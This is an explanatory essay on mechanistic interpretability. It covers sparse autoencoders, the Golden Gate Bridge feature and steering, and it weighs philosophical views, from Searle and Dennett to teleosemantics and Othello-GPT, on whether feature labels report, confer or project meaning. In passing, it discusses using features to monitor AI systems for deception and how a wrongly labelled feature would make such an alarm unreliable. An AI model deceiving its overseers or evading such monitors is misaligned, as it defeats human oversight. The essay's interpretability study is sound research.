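# Do human labels for a language model's features report, confer or project meaning?

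## How a feature is found, named and steered

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining what happens inside them. Inside a large language model (a system, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that continues text), researchers find long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. They commonly train a second, simpler network to break these lists into recurring components, which they call features. If a feature seems to have a theme, they give it a label, a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". To check the label, they turn the feature up or down while the model runs, which they call steering, and see how the output changes.

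It is an open question what such a label does, and people who agree on all the experimental results can still disagree about it. The label may report a meaning that the internal state already had, or help confer a meaning that the state lacked. Or the interpreter may be projecting their own concept onto a state that has no meaning or a different one. The answer has some practical importance. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has suggested that features might help monitor AI systems for deception, and an alarm based on a feature labeled "deception" would be unreliable if the label were wrong.

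### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token has a vector, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers called activations. The vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number. Each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which carries the vector from layer to layer. Part of what a layer adds comes from neurons, units that each compute one number. A neuron "fires" when that number is large.

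Some neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. By contrast, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires for only one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a neuron is considered polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

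The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space can have only as many directions at exact right angles as it has dimensions, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more if the angles can be slightly off 90 degrees. The directions then interfere with one another, because a reading along one picks up a little of whatever lies along the others. This interference is tolerable if few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most text.

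If that is right, we should expect polysemantic neurons. Each neuron is one axis in the space of a layer's activations. A slanted direction has components along many axes, and each axis contributes to many slanted directions, so anyone who studies neurons one at a time will see a jumble of features. Cammarata disputed the hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that the classic examples have more ordinary causes, such as design problems in an early image model, and that most neurons are readable as they are. This was a change of mind for Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis.

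### The sparse autoencoder

If the interesting units are slanted directions, someone has to find them, and nobody can list them in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild every activation vector as a sum of a few of them. It has two layers. The first is the encoder, which measures how strongly each feature is present in a vector x:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

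Here i numbers the features, W<sup>enc</sup> holds the direction along which the encoder takes each reading, b<sup>enc</sup> is an adjustable offset (the bias), and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, adds the features back together:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Each feature contributes its own direction, multiplied by its reading. This decoder direction is the thing that later gets a name. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

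$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activation and so trains the SAE to rebuild each vector from a few features and leave the rest at zero. The number λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, while rebuilding exactly the same vectors.

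Neither term of the loss measures meaning. The training data carry no labels, and nobody specifies that there should be a direction for bridges. Many of the resulting features still have a theme that a person can recognise, but this is an empirical finding, not something built into the mathematics. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for what they want, and that it isn't clear what the "ground truth" objective would be.

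A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let the activation vector be x = (1, 2), and suppose one feature has the bias -0.2 and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The encoder and decoder share this direction here, though in a real SAE they can differ. The encoder computes 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and adding the bias gives 2. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the feature's activation is 2. If no other feature is active and the decoder's bias is zero, the rebuilt vector is 2d = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from x leaves (-0.2, 0.4), so the squared error is 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the total loss is 0.4.

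Steering changes x by adding a multiple of the same direction, d. Suppose a researcher wants to clamp the feature at 10, which means to hold it at that value. The feature stands at 2, so the researcher adds 8 more units of d, and x moves to x + 8d = (1 + 4.8, 2 + 6.4) = (5.8, 8.4). The new vector is more than four times as long as the old one. Running the encoder on it gives 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.8 × 8.4 = 10.2, and adding the bias brings the reading to 10. The part of x that the dictionary failed to capture, (-0.2, 0.4), is unchanged. The later layers of the model receive (5.8, 8.4) instead of (1, 2) and compute as usual.

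### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In the best-known use of the procedure, from May 2024, Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model (they withheld its exact size). They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Templeton and colleagues report that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and that the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the largest dictionary's features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

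The famous feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. To label a feature, researchers look at the passages that activate it most strongly (the paper shows examples from the top 20) and ask what those passages have in common. This feature was easy to label because its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Other features were harder to name. One feature in the smallest dictionary was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it did not detect typos in general. But it was active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, and the researchers settled on "code error". The label was a hypothesis that they revised as they looked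 at more cases. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so Templeton and colleagues also had a language model write descriptions and then tested how well these predicted activations on new text.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" can be wrong for a feature in two ways: the feature might fire when the bridge is nowhere in the text (a failure of specificity), or fail to fire when it is there (a failure of sensitivity). To measure specificity, "Scaling Monosemanticity" had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label matched the text at roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature). Strong activations fit the label very well. Weaker ones fit less well and included text about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

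Sensitivity was harder to test, because nobody has a neutral way to collect all the text about a concept. As a basic check, the researchers took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on each sentence. It also responded to a photograph of the bridge, although the SAE had trained on text alone. Features with similar directions included those for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in San Francisco.

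The researchers then steered the model by clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had observed for it. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally says that it is an AI model and has none. With the feature clamped, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…". The researchers also steered the code error feature. When they clamped it to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

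The researchers labelled each feature by looking only at the inputs that activated it, and they steered the model in contexts where the feature was inactive, so they had not built in the match between label and output. They call the match compelling evidence that their interpretations fit how the model uses the features, though how much it proves about meaning is disputed.

In the same week, Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. According to Anthropic, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The steering changed the model's activations and left its weights unchanged. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed that it had not given the model a hidden instruction to play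 a bridge or trained it further on bridge-related text.

The tools have since changed. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the dictionary with sentences. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. In July, Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, and had found "bridge" and "California" among the topics in a part of the model's internal state that it calls J-Space. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that by December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted much of its effort from decomposing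 whole models into components towards nearer-term safety work. But the newer methods also end with a person or a model putting words to an internal state, so the question about labels still applies to them, largely unchanged.

### Vehicle and content

Part of the difficulty is that the word "feature" is ambiguous. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples of interpretability researchers using it for two different things. In some passages, features are parts of the network, arranged in layers and connected by weights. In others, they are things in the world or in the input that the network detects, such as a dog's head or a cat's whiskers. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for what a neuron responds to, but they also use it for curve detectors, which are parts of a network.

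Anthropic's announcement of Golden Gate Claude also shifts between two descriptions of a feature within two paragraphs. It introduces features as "concepts" that activate when the model reads relevant text, then describes the one for the bridge as a specific combination of neurons. That combination is certainly something inside Claude, but whether it is a concept of the bridge is a further question.

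Williams recommends the standard philosophical remedy, which is to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In Claude, the candidate vehicle is direction 31,164,353, and the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a proposal about its content. From here on, "feature" refers only to the vehicle. This removes the confusion and separates the question of which internal items carry content from the question of what content they carry.

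An SAE helps answer at most the question about vehicles, because it produces only directions, each of which is a list of numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add a condition on vehicles that many machine learning researchers skip. In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation pattern in the middle of a network, but in the stricter philosophical sense it means a component whose *function* is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Correlation with text about bridges is not enough to meet that condition. Explaining what fixes a vehicle's content also requires a theory of content, and there are several rival theories.

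If a feature has content, its activations can also be correct or incorrect, so the choice of label is more than a matter of taste. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, such as Alcatraz. This is a small error, or noise, if the feature's content is the bridge, but the same activation is accurate if the content is something like "famous sights of San Francisco, the bridge above all".

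### What a label may do

Philosophers also distinguish states by where their content comes from. They use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, as a thought or a sentence is, rather than intending to do something. A state has derived intentionality if it is about something only because someone interprets it, uses it or intends it that way. For example, a knot in a handkerchief can be about a dentist's appointment only because of the person who tied it. A state has original intentionality if its being about something doesn't come from any interpreter or user. The usual example is a person's memory of the appointment, which seems to be about the appointment whether or not anyone else interprets it.

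A label *reports* if the feature already had the content that the label attributes to it. It *confers* if attaching the label, and then treating the feature accordingly, helps give the feature that content. It *projects* if it attributes content that the feature does not have. Reporting does not require the feature to have original intentionality. Someone who writes "fuel" on an unmarked fuel gauge reports the gauge's content, even though that content comes entirely from the engineers who built it.

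The most tempting evidence that labels report meaning is how widely the bridge feature responded before anyone had named it. The SAE picked out the direction without any labels, and the direction responded to Greek, Korean and a photograph. The label, which was chosen without using steering results, then matched what happened under steering. It is natural to think that the researchers found something that was already there, much as one might work out what a word means in a foreign language.

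The view that labels confer meaning looks more attractive given how people later used the feature. In a public Anthropic demo, visitors clicked on a Golden Gate logo and got a model with that one direction turned up. If the model had talked about the Brooklyn Bridge instead, they would have said it was broken. That standard of success came from the label and the product around it. Similarly, once a safety team connects a "deception" feature to an alarm, the feature's activity counts as a warning of deception, and as a false alarm when there is no deception.

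What the labels leave out may suggest that they project meaning. Templeton and colleagues wrote the bridge label from the strongest activations, but the feature also responds weakly to other landmarks. They acknowledge that their interpretations may slightly misstate what a feature does. The labels also depend on the choice of dictionary, since the smallest has a single "San Francisco" feature where the largest has eleven narrower ones. Perhaps the best example is the feature they labelled "transit infrastructure", which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. A city planner would recognise that category, but something like "a way through" fits the list at least as well, and it is hard to tell from the examples alone whether either phrase captures what the feature does in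 the model.

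## The view that all the meaning comes from the interpreter

On one view, a feature means nothing until someone interprets it, so there is little point in asking whether "transit infrastructure" or "a way through" better captures its meaning. Any content the feature has is derived from interpretation, and using a label to describe what the model itself represents is projection. Philosophers developed the arguments for this view before language models existed. They were writing about ordinary computer programs, but the arguments also apply to features with a few changes.

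### The arguments about computers

The best-known argument for this view is the Chinese room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for which shapes to pass out in response to which shapes come in. He knows no Chinese, but the rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer that follows the same rules has nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

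Searle holds that computers' apparent intentionality, the way their output seems to be about things, is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". On his account, people are speaking only metaphorically when they say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature or that an automatic door knows when to open. They talk this way because tools are extensions of human purposes.

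The Chinese room argument is about whole programs, whereas a feature is one state inside a running program. Searle's later argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* is more relevant to features. He distinguishes a thing's intrinsic properties from observer-relative ones, which it has only because someone regards it or uses it in a certain way. Mass is intrinsic, for example, while being a chair is observer-relative. A natural object might have the shape of a chair, but it wouldn't function as a chair until somebody treated it as one.

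Searle thinks that computation, like being a chair, depends on an observer. On a loose enough definition, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. He allows that a stricter definition, which required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks somebody would still have to treat a system's physical states as symbols for it to count as computing.

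Someone who applies this to features can accept nearly everything in the Golden Gate Bridge study. The inputs that activate the feature and the effects of steering it are facts about the model, just as a rock's shape is a fact about the rock. But on this view, no experiment could find the further fact that the direction *stands for* the bridge, as no geologist could find that the rock was a chair.

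Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how a system's symbols could have a meaning of their own and not one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares the problem to learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad proposed giving a machine's symbols meaning by connecting them to things through the senses, and he thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the connection. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the dictionary learner. The bridge feature's response to a photograph is some evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet was not entirely in that position, though a photograph provides far less contact with a bridge than walking across it does.

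The philosopher John Haugeland drew the same contrast in terms of original and derived meaning. The words in a book have derived meaning, which comes from the thoughts of the people who write and read them. If a computer's symbols also have derived meaning, they mean only what we take them to mean.

### The argument applied to a feature

Put together, the case against features runs as follows:

1. A feature's activity correlates with many things.
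2. Nothing in the correlations selects one of these things as what the feature is about.
3. The labeller selects one.
4. So the aboutness is the labeller's and not the feature's.

Nobody disputes the first step, that the bridge feature's activity correlates with the bridge, the words "Golden Gate", talk of San Francisco landmarks and much else. The second step is also hard to deny, because correlations alone can't make the feature's activity a mistake. If the feature is active on a passage about Alcatraz, its correlation with the bridge gets slightly weaker and its correlation with tourist attractions gets slightly stronger. That activity is a mistake only if something already determines what the feature is about.

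The argument has a gap, though, because something else about the model may select a content even if correlation doesn't. To close the gap, the second step must make the stronger claim that nothing about the model, including its history and internal workings, selects a content.

Some rival views reject different parts of this argument. Those who think that training gives features meaning reject the stronger step, because they hold that a history of selection can settle which content a feature has when correlation leaves that open. Those who trace the meaning to human purposes can accept that step, but they reject the third, because they hold that the content depends on what designers and users rely on the feature for, and a labeller can get that wrong. Those who regard labels as useful descriptions reject the conclusion. They don't think aboutness must belong to either the feature or the labeller,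 so long as the label helps people predict what the model will do.

The third step can also make labelling sound freer than it is. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another. With a few dozen letters, usually only one decoding gives sensible English, so the code-breaker finds the reading rather than choosing it. Something similar could be true of a feature whose activations across millions of passages rule out nearly every label. A defender of the interpreter view can answer that the cipher has a correct reading only because somebody wrote the message, and nobody wrote the feature. That seems fair, but it moves the argument from what labellers do to where features come from.

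### A thermometer, a tree ring and a word

A feature that no one has looked at yet is unlike a word in a book in most respects. The word "bridge" means what it does by convention, and a different string of letters would have worked as well. The link between direction 31,164,353 and the Golden Gate Bridge is causal rather than conventional, since text about the bridge makes the feature active.

In that respect the feature is more like a tree ring, whose width depends partly on the weather in the year it grew. A wide ring may be good evidence of a wet year, but nobody made it to record the weather, so it isn't about the wet year, at least until a scientist uses it that way. A thermometer's reading also varies with its surroundings, but people built the thermometer to measure temperature, so a high reading on a cold day counts as an error.

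An unlabelled feature seems closest to the tree ring in its origin, since no engineer set out to build a bridge detector. But later layers compute the output from activations that include the feature, and steering it changes the output, as if the widths of a tree's old rings affected how many leaves it grew. A thermometer that controls a boiler has this kind of influence too. That would not persuade Searle, who uses the thermostat as an example of something that understands nothing. But the difference from the tree ring is important to people who think content depends on how a system uses its states.

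A feature is also somewhat like a word, but not in a way that helps the interpreter view. The model learned from text whose writers were referring to the bridge. If the feature's content is derived, it could have come from those writers during training, before anyone labelled the feature. The label would then still report that content, as with the unmarked fuel gauge.

### Outputs and internal states

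Recent work on language models often uses these arguments to reach conclusions about the models' outputs rather than their features. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an expression has a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. On their view, if a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, the person's intention settles whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but nothing settles this when a model produces the sentence unprompted. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such text.

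Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the features are meaningless, because a state can represent something without being an intention or belonging to a system that has intentions. Neuroscientists describe certain cells in a frog's visual system as bug detectors, and nobody thinks those cells intend to communicate about bugs. Conversely, a feature with definite content would not show that the model meant anything by its sentences.

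In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) draws on Searle and Harnad to argue that language models, including their internal states, have only derived intentionality and so can't be morally responsible for what they produce. Keshet compares them to a thermometer. If its reading is wrong, it has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person would be in thinking there is a dog in an empty yard.

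Keshet reasons mainly from how models work in general. Training rewards them for predicting the next token, and the objective encodes statistical regularities in language, not truth. This is weak evidence about features, because a model may need quite a lot of internal structure to earn that reward. Keshet also requires more than the question about labels does, since an intrinsically intentional state has to be meaningful *for* the subject that has it. A feature might be about the bridge without an interpreter's help even if it means nothing to any subject.

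On the other side, Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects Searle's premise that manipulating symbols by rule is never sufficient for meaning. Someone outside the Chinese room could ask for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook can't list all the answers and must contain a general method. Choi defines meaning over a domain as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs. By that definition, a system with the right method needs nothing further to have meaning, provided correctness in the domain can be specified.

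With this proviso, meaning may still depend on an interpreter, because Searle can ask who specifies which outputs are correct. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to a separate treatment. Even where the definition applies, it attributes meaning to a whole procedure, which leaves open whether any single direction inside a model has content.

### Dennett's vending machine

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, writes that the usual way to resist Searle is to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that it is derived and argued that human intentionality is too.

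Dennett's example is a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a physical state, Q. Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it in Q, and people call this a mistake. It counts as a mistake only because the device's designers, owners and users share the intention that it detect quarters. Nothing in the physics makes it a quarter detector rather than a detector of quarters or slugs.

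Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter. The device still enters Q for the same objects, but in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Searle could agree with all of this so far. When Dennett suggested a vending machine to a group of philosophers as a simple example of misrepresentation, Jerry Fodor objected that the example was irrelevant, because Searle was right that such artefacts have only derived intentionality.

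Dennett then applies the same rules to people. In his thought experiment, you want to see the 25th century, so you build a robot to carry you in hibernation until then. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years, in circumstances you can't foresee, so you design it to form its own plans. Searle would say that however clever these plans become, their meaning derives from your purpose in building the robot. Dennett claims that people are in the same position. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he describes organisms as survival machines for their genes, with natural selection as the designer. On this view, a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

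Dennett still regards human intentionality as real, but he denies that there are any facts about what our thoughts mean beyond the best account of what the states involved are for. If two such accounts are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right.

This would make "merely derived" a much weaker criticism. A feature's content would have the same general standing as a thought's, although the feature would still need a purpose or history to give it content. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the suggestion as too radical, given that the biology behind it was uncontroversial. But one can accept the biology and still doubt that selection gives meaning in the way a designer does.

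### Where interpreters get their own meaning

Nanay has two objections along these lines. One draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that selection only eliminates. On his view, mutation and inheritance explain why an animal has a trait, and the deaths of relatives who lacked it add nothing to the explanation. Other philosophers reject this argument, at least for selection that accumulates changes over generations, so Dennett's reply depends on an unsettled dispute in the philosophy of biology.

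In the other objection, Nanay argues that Dennett can't explain what makes today's hearts the same type as the hearts that selection favoured in the past. A corkscrew has the function of opening bottles because someone designed that object, or objects of its type, to open them. Selection didn't act on today's hearts themselves, so their function has to come from their type. Defining that type by function would be circular, because function is what Dennett is trying to explain. Shape can't define it, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestry but are different types of trait. Nanay adds that none of this shows that computers can't think. The objection is also weaker for a language model's features, because a finished model runs on the same weights that training shaped, or on exact copies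 of them.

A more general worry is that derived meaning has to come from somewhere. If a state has meaning only because an interpreter gives it one, the interpreter's own thoughts must already have meaning. If their meaning is also derived, they need a further interpreter, and so on. Haugeland called the problem of how the first meanings arise "the mystery of original meaning".

Searle stops the regress at the brain, whose biology he thinks produces intentionality much as other biological processes produce milk or sugar. The four-step argument is awkward for him because it can also be applied to the brain. A nerve cell in the labeller's brain may be active when the labeller thinks of the bridge, but its activity, like the feature's, correlates with many things, and the correlations don't determine which of them it represents. If that were enough to deny that the feature has content, it would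 be enough to deny that the cell does, and a brain made of such cells would have no obvious source of meaning to give the feature. Searle replies that brains have the right causal powers, but he doesn't identify them, and he treats it as an empirical question whether anything made of different material could have them too.

Automated labelling raises a stranger difficulty for the interpreter view. If models have no meaning of their own, a label that a language model wrote means nothing until a person reads it. The view then seems to imply that the feature gets its meaning when someone reads the label.

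Dennett stops the regress at natural selection, which has no thoughts and interprets nothing. If selection can still give a brain state content, then that state has original intentionality in the usual sense, and Dennett's disagreement with Searle would then be partly over the word "derived". A defender of the interpreter view would also need some reason why training couldn't give content to features in the same way.

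## The view that training gives features meaning before anyone names them

Several philosophers think that training gives content to some of a model's internal states, much as natural selection gives content to states of the brain. If they are right, a feature can be about the Golden Gate Bridge before anyone has looked at the feature, and whoever labels it either reports that content or gets it wrong. These philosophers need to explain how training selects one content over others, preferably with conditions that researchers can check.

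### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for part of a language model to represent a property. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She pairs each condition with an experiment.

The test for information uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. Suppose the property is whether a sentence has a singular or a plural subject. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the subject's number. The amount of information is

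$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where Z is the property, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a certain amount of information. If half of the subjects are singular, there is one bit of uncertainty to start with. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

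Information is easy to find, as the tree ring example showed. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same point about networks, where activations can share a lot of information with something without any state representing it. Harding's second condition, that the model uses the information, is meant to rule out such cases. To test for use, researchers edit the activations so that probes can no longer read the property from them, and check whether the model's output gets worse. In one of her examples, BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". If erasing the information about grammatical number made BERT indifferent between the two verbs, it would seem to have been using that information.

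But the same activations may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure, and the edit might have disrupted that by accident. Harding therefore requires the edit to leave the readings of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Researchers can only check the properties they think of, and she accepts that representation, measured this way, comes in degrees.

Misrepresenting a property is different from carrying no information about it. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. They could edit the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word.

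In *Representation in large language models* (2025), Yetman proposes conditions on information and use similar to Harding's but drops the one on error. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, and Yetman replies that neither explains anything on its own. That may be a good reason not to demand evidence of error before calling something a representation, but the error condition still seems worth keeping for labels. If a feature could never misrepresent the bridge, nobody would have a reason to prefer the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco sights".

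### What a history of selection adds

In Harding's tests, the experimenter supplies the property, the task and the measure of how well the model does the task. A defender of the interpreter view could therefore say that the standard of error came from outside the model, just as the label did.

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories, a state represents whatever it was selected to carry information about during the system's history of evolution, learning or training. The usual comparison is with the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, so pumping is their function and the noise isn't. A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, whatever anyone thinks its function is.

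Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023; final version February 2026) apply this approach to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They illustrate it with cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. These cells also respond during a well-known illusion in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. Evolution favoured the cells because they responded to real edges, so their response to the illusion is an error.

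Applied to a feature, the theory has three parts:

1. The feature carries information about something, perhaps indirectly.
2. Later parts of the model use the feature because it carries that information.
3. Training preserved or strengthened the feature because carrying that information helped the model succeed.

A feature that meets all three conditions misrepresents when it is active but the thing it represents is absent, even if nobody has interpreted the feature.

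A language model has no ancestors that survived by representing things well, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the relevant functions can also come from processes other than biological evolution. Teleosemantic theories count some learning within a lifetime as selection. Training a network is more like that kind of learning than like breeding, because it repeatedly adjusts one network instead of choosing among many.

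Coelho Mollo and Millière accept an odd consequence of relying on history. If the random weights of a new network happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly, the network would give the same answers and its features would respond to the same text. But none of those features would represent anything, because no training selected them. Some people will take this as a reason to reject the theory, though it is less strange if one thinks of a perfect forgery of a banknote, which differs from a real note only in where it came from. On this view, experiments on a finished model can't settle whether a label reports a content, because that also depends on how the model came to have the feature.

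### Two routes from training to content

Companies usually train a chatbot in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, companies train it further to make it more helpful and accurate, often using people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns fine-tuning. If raters always prefer the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods, training makes such answers more likely and so favours internal states that help the model produce them. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world and not only on which words tend to follow which, these states acquire a function whose standard of success lies outside language. The model can still make many mistakes, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

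Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), doubts that fine-tuning can be what gives a model content. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, and he thinks it would be odd if a fairly marginal procedure like fine-tuning made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system doesn't have to be impressive to have content, since many simple animals have internal states with content. I find this convincing as a defence of the principle. But if most features form during pre-training, fine-tuning has to give them a new function, and it may do so only for those that affect the answers people rated.

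Their second, more tentative argument is that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model's states content about the world. The model's immediate function is to predict the next token, but doing this well may require tracking the situation that the text describes. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network with limited capacity will often predict better by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions of it, and training will favour the states that do the tracking. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to produce content about the world only in limited domains, such as games with strict rules.

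Both routes also need a causal link between the model and the world. For a model trained on text, that link runs through the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but can still think about it because they have heard or read about it from others.

### Othello-GPT

The best evidence for the second route comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

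Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. They gave it 20 million randomly generated legal games and never told it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. They also trained a version on data that excluded every game opening on C5, one of the four possible first moves. This version made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen, so memorising games can't explain the result.

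They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes, which take readings along fixed directions, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. But a nonlinear probe is a small neural network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that it might have computed the board state itself from whatever the model stored.

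Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. Accuracy rose to as much as 99.6%. This is a sensible way to store the board because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players.

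Some of that accuracy is easy to get, since a square stays occupied once someone has played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probe with a baseline that predicted the board as if no disc ever changed colour. The probe was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. The activations must therefore carry information about the colour changes, which are the hard part to predict. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, also learned the board layout in similar ways.

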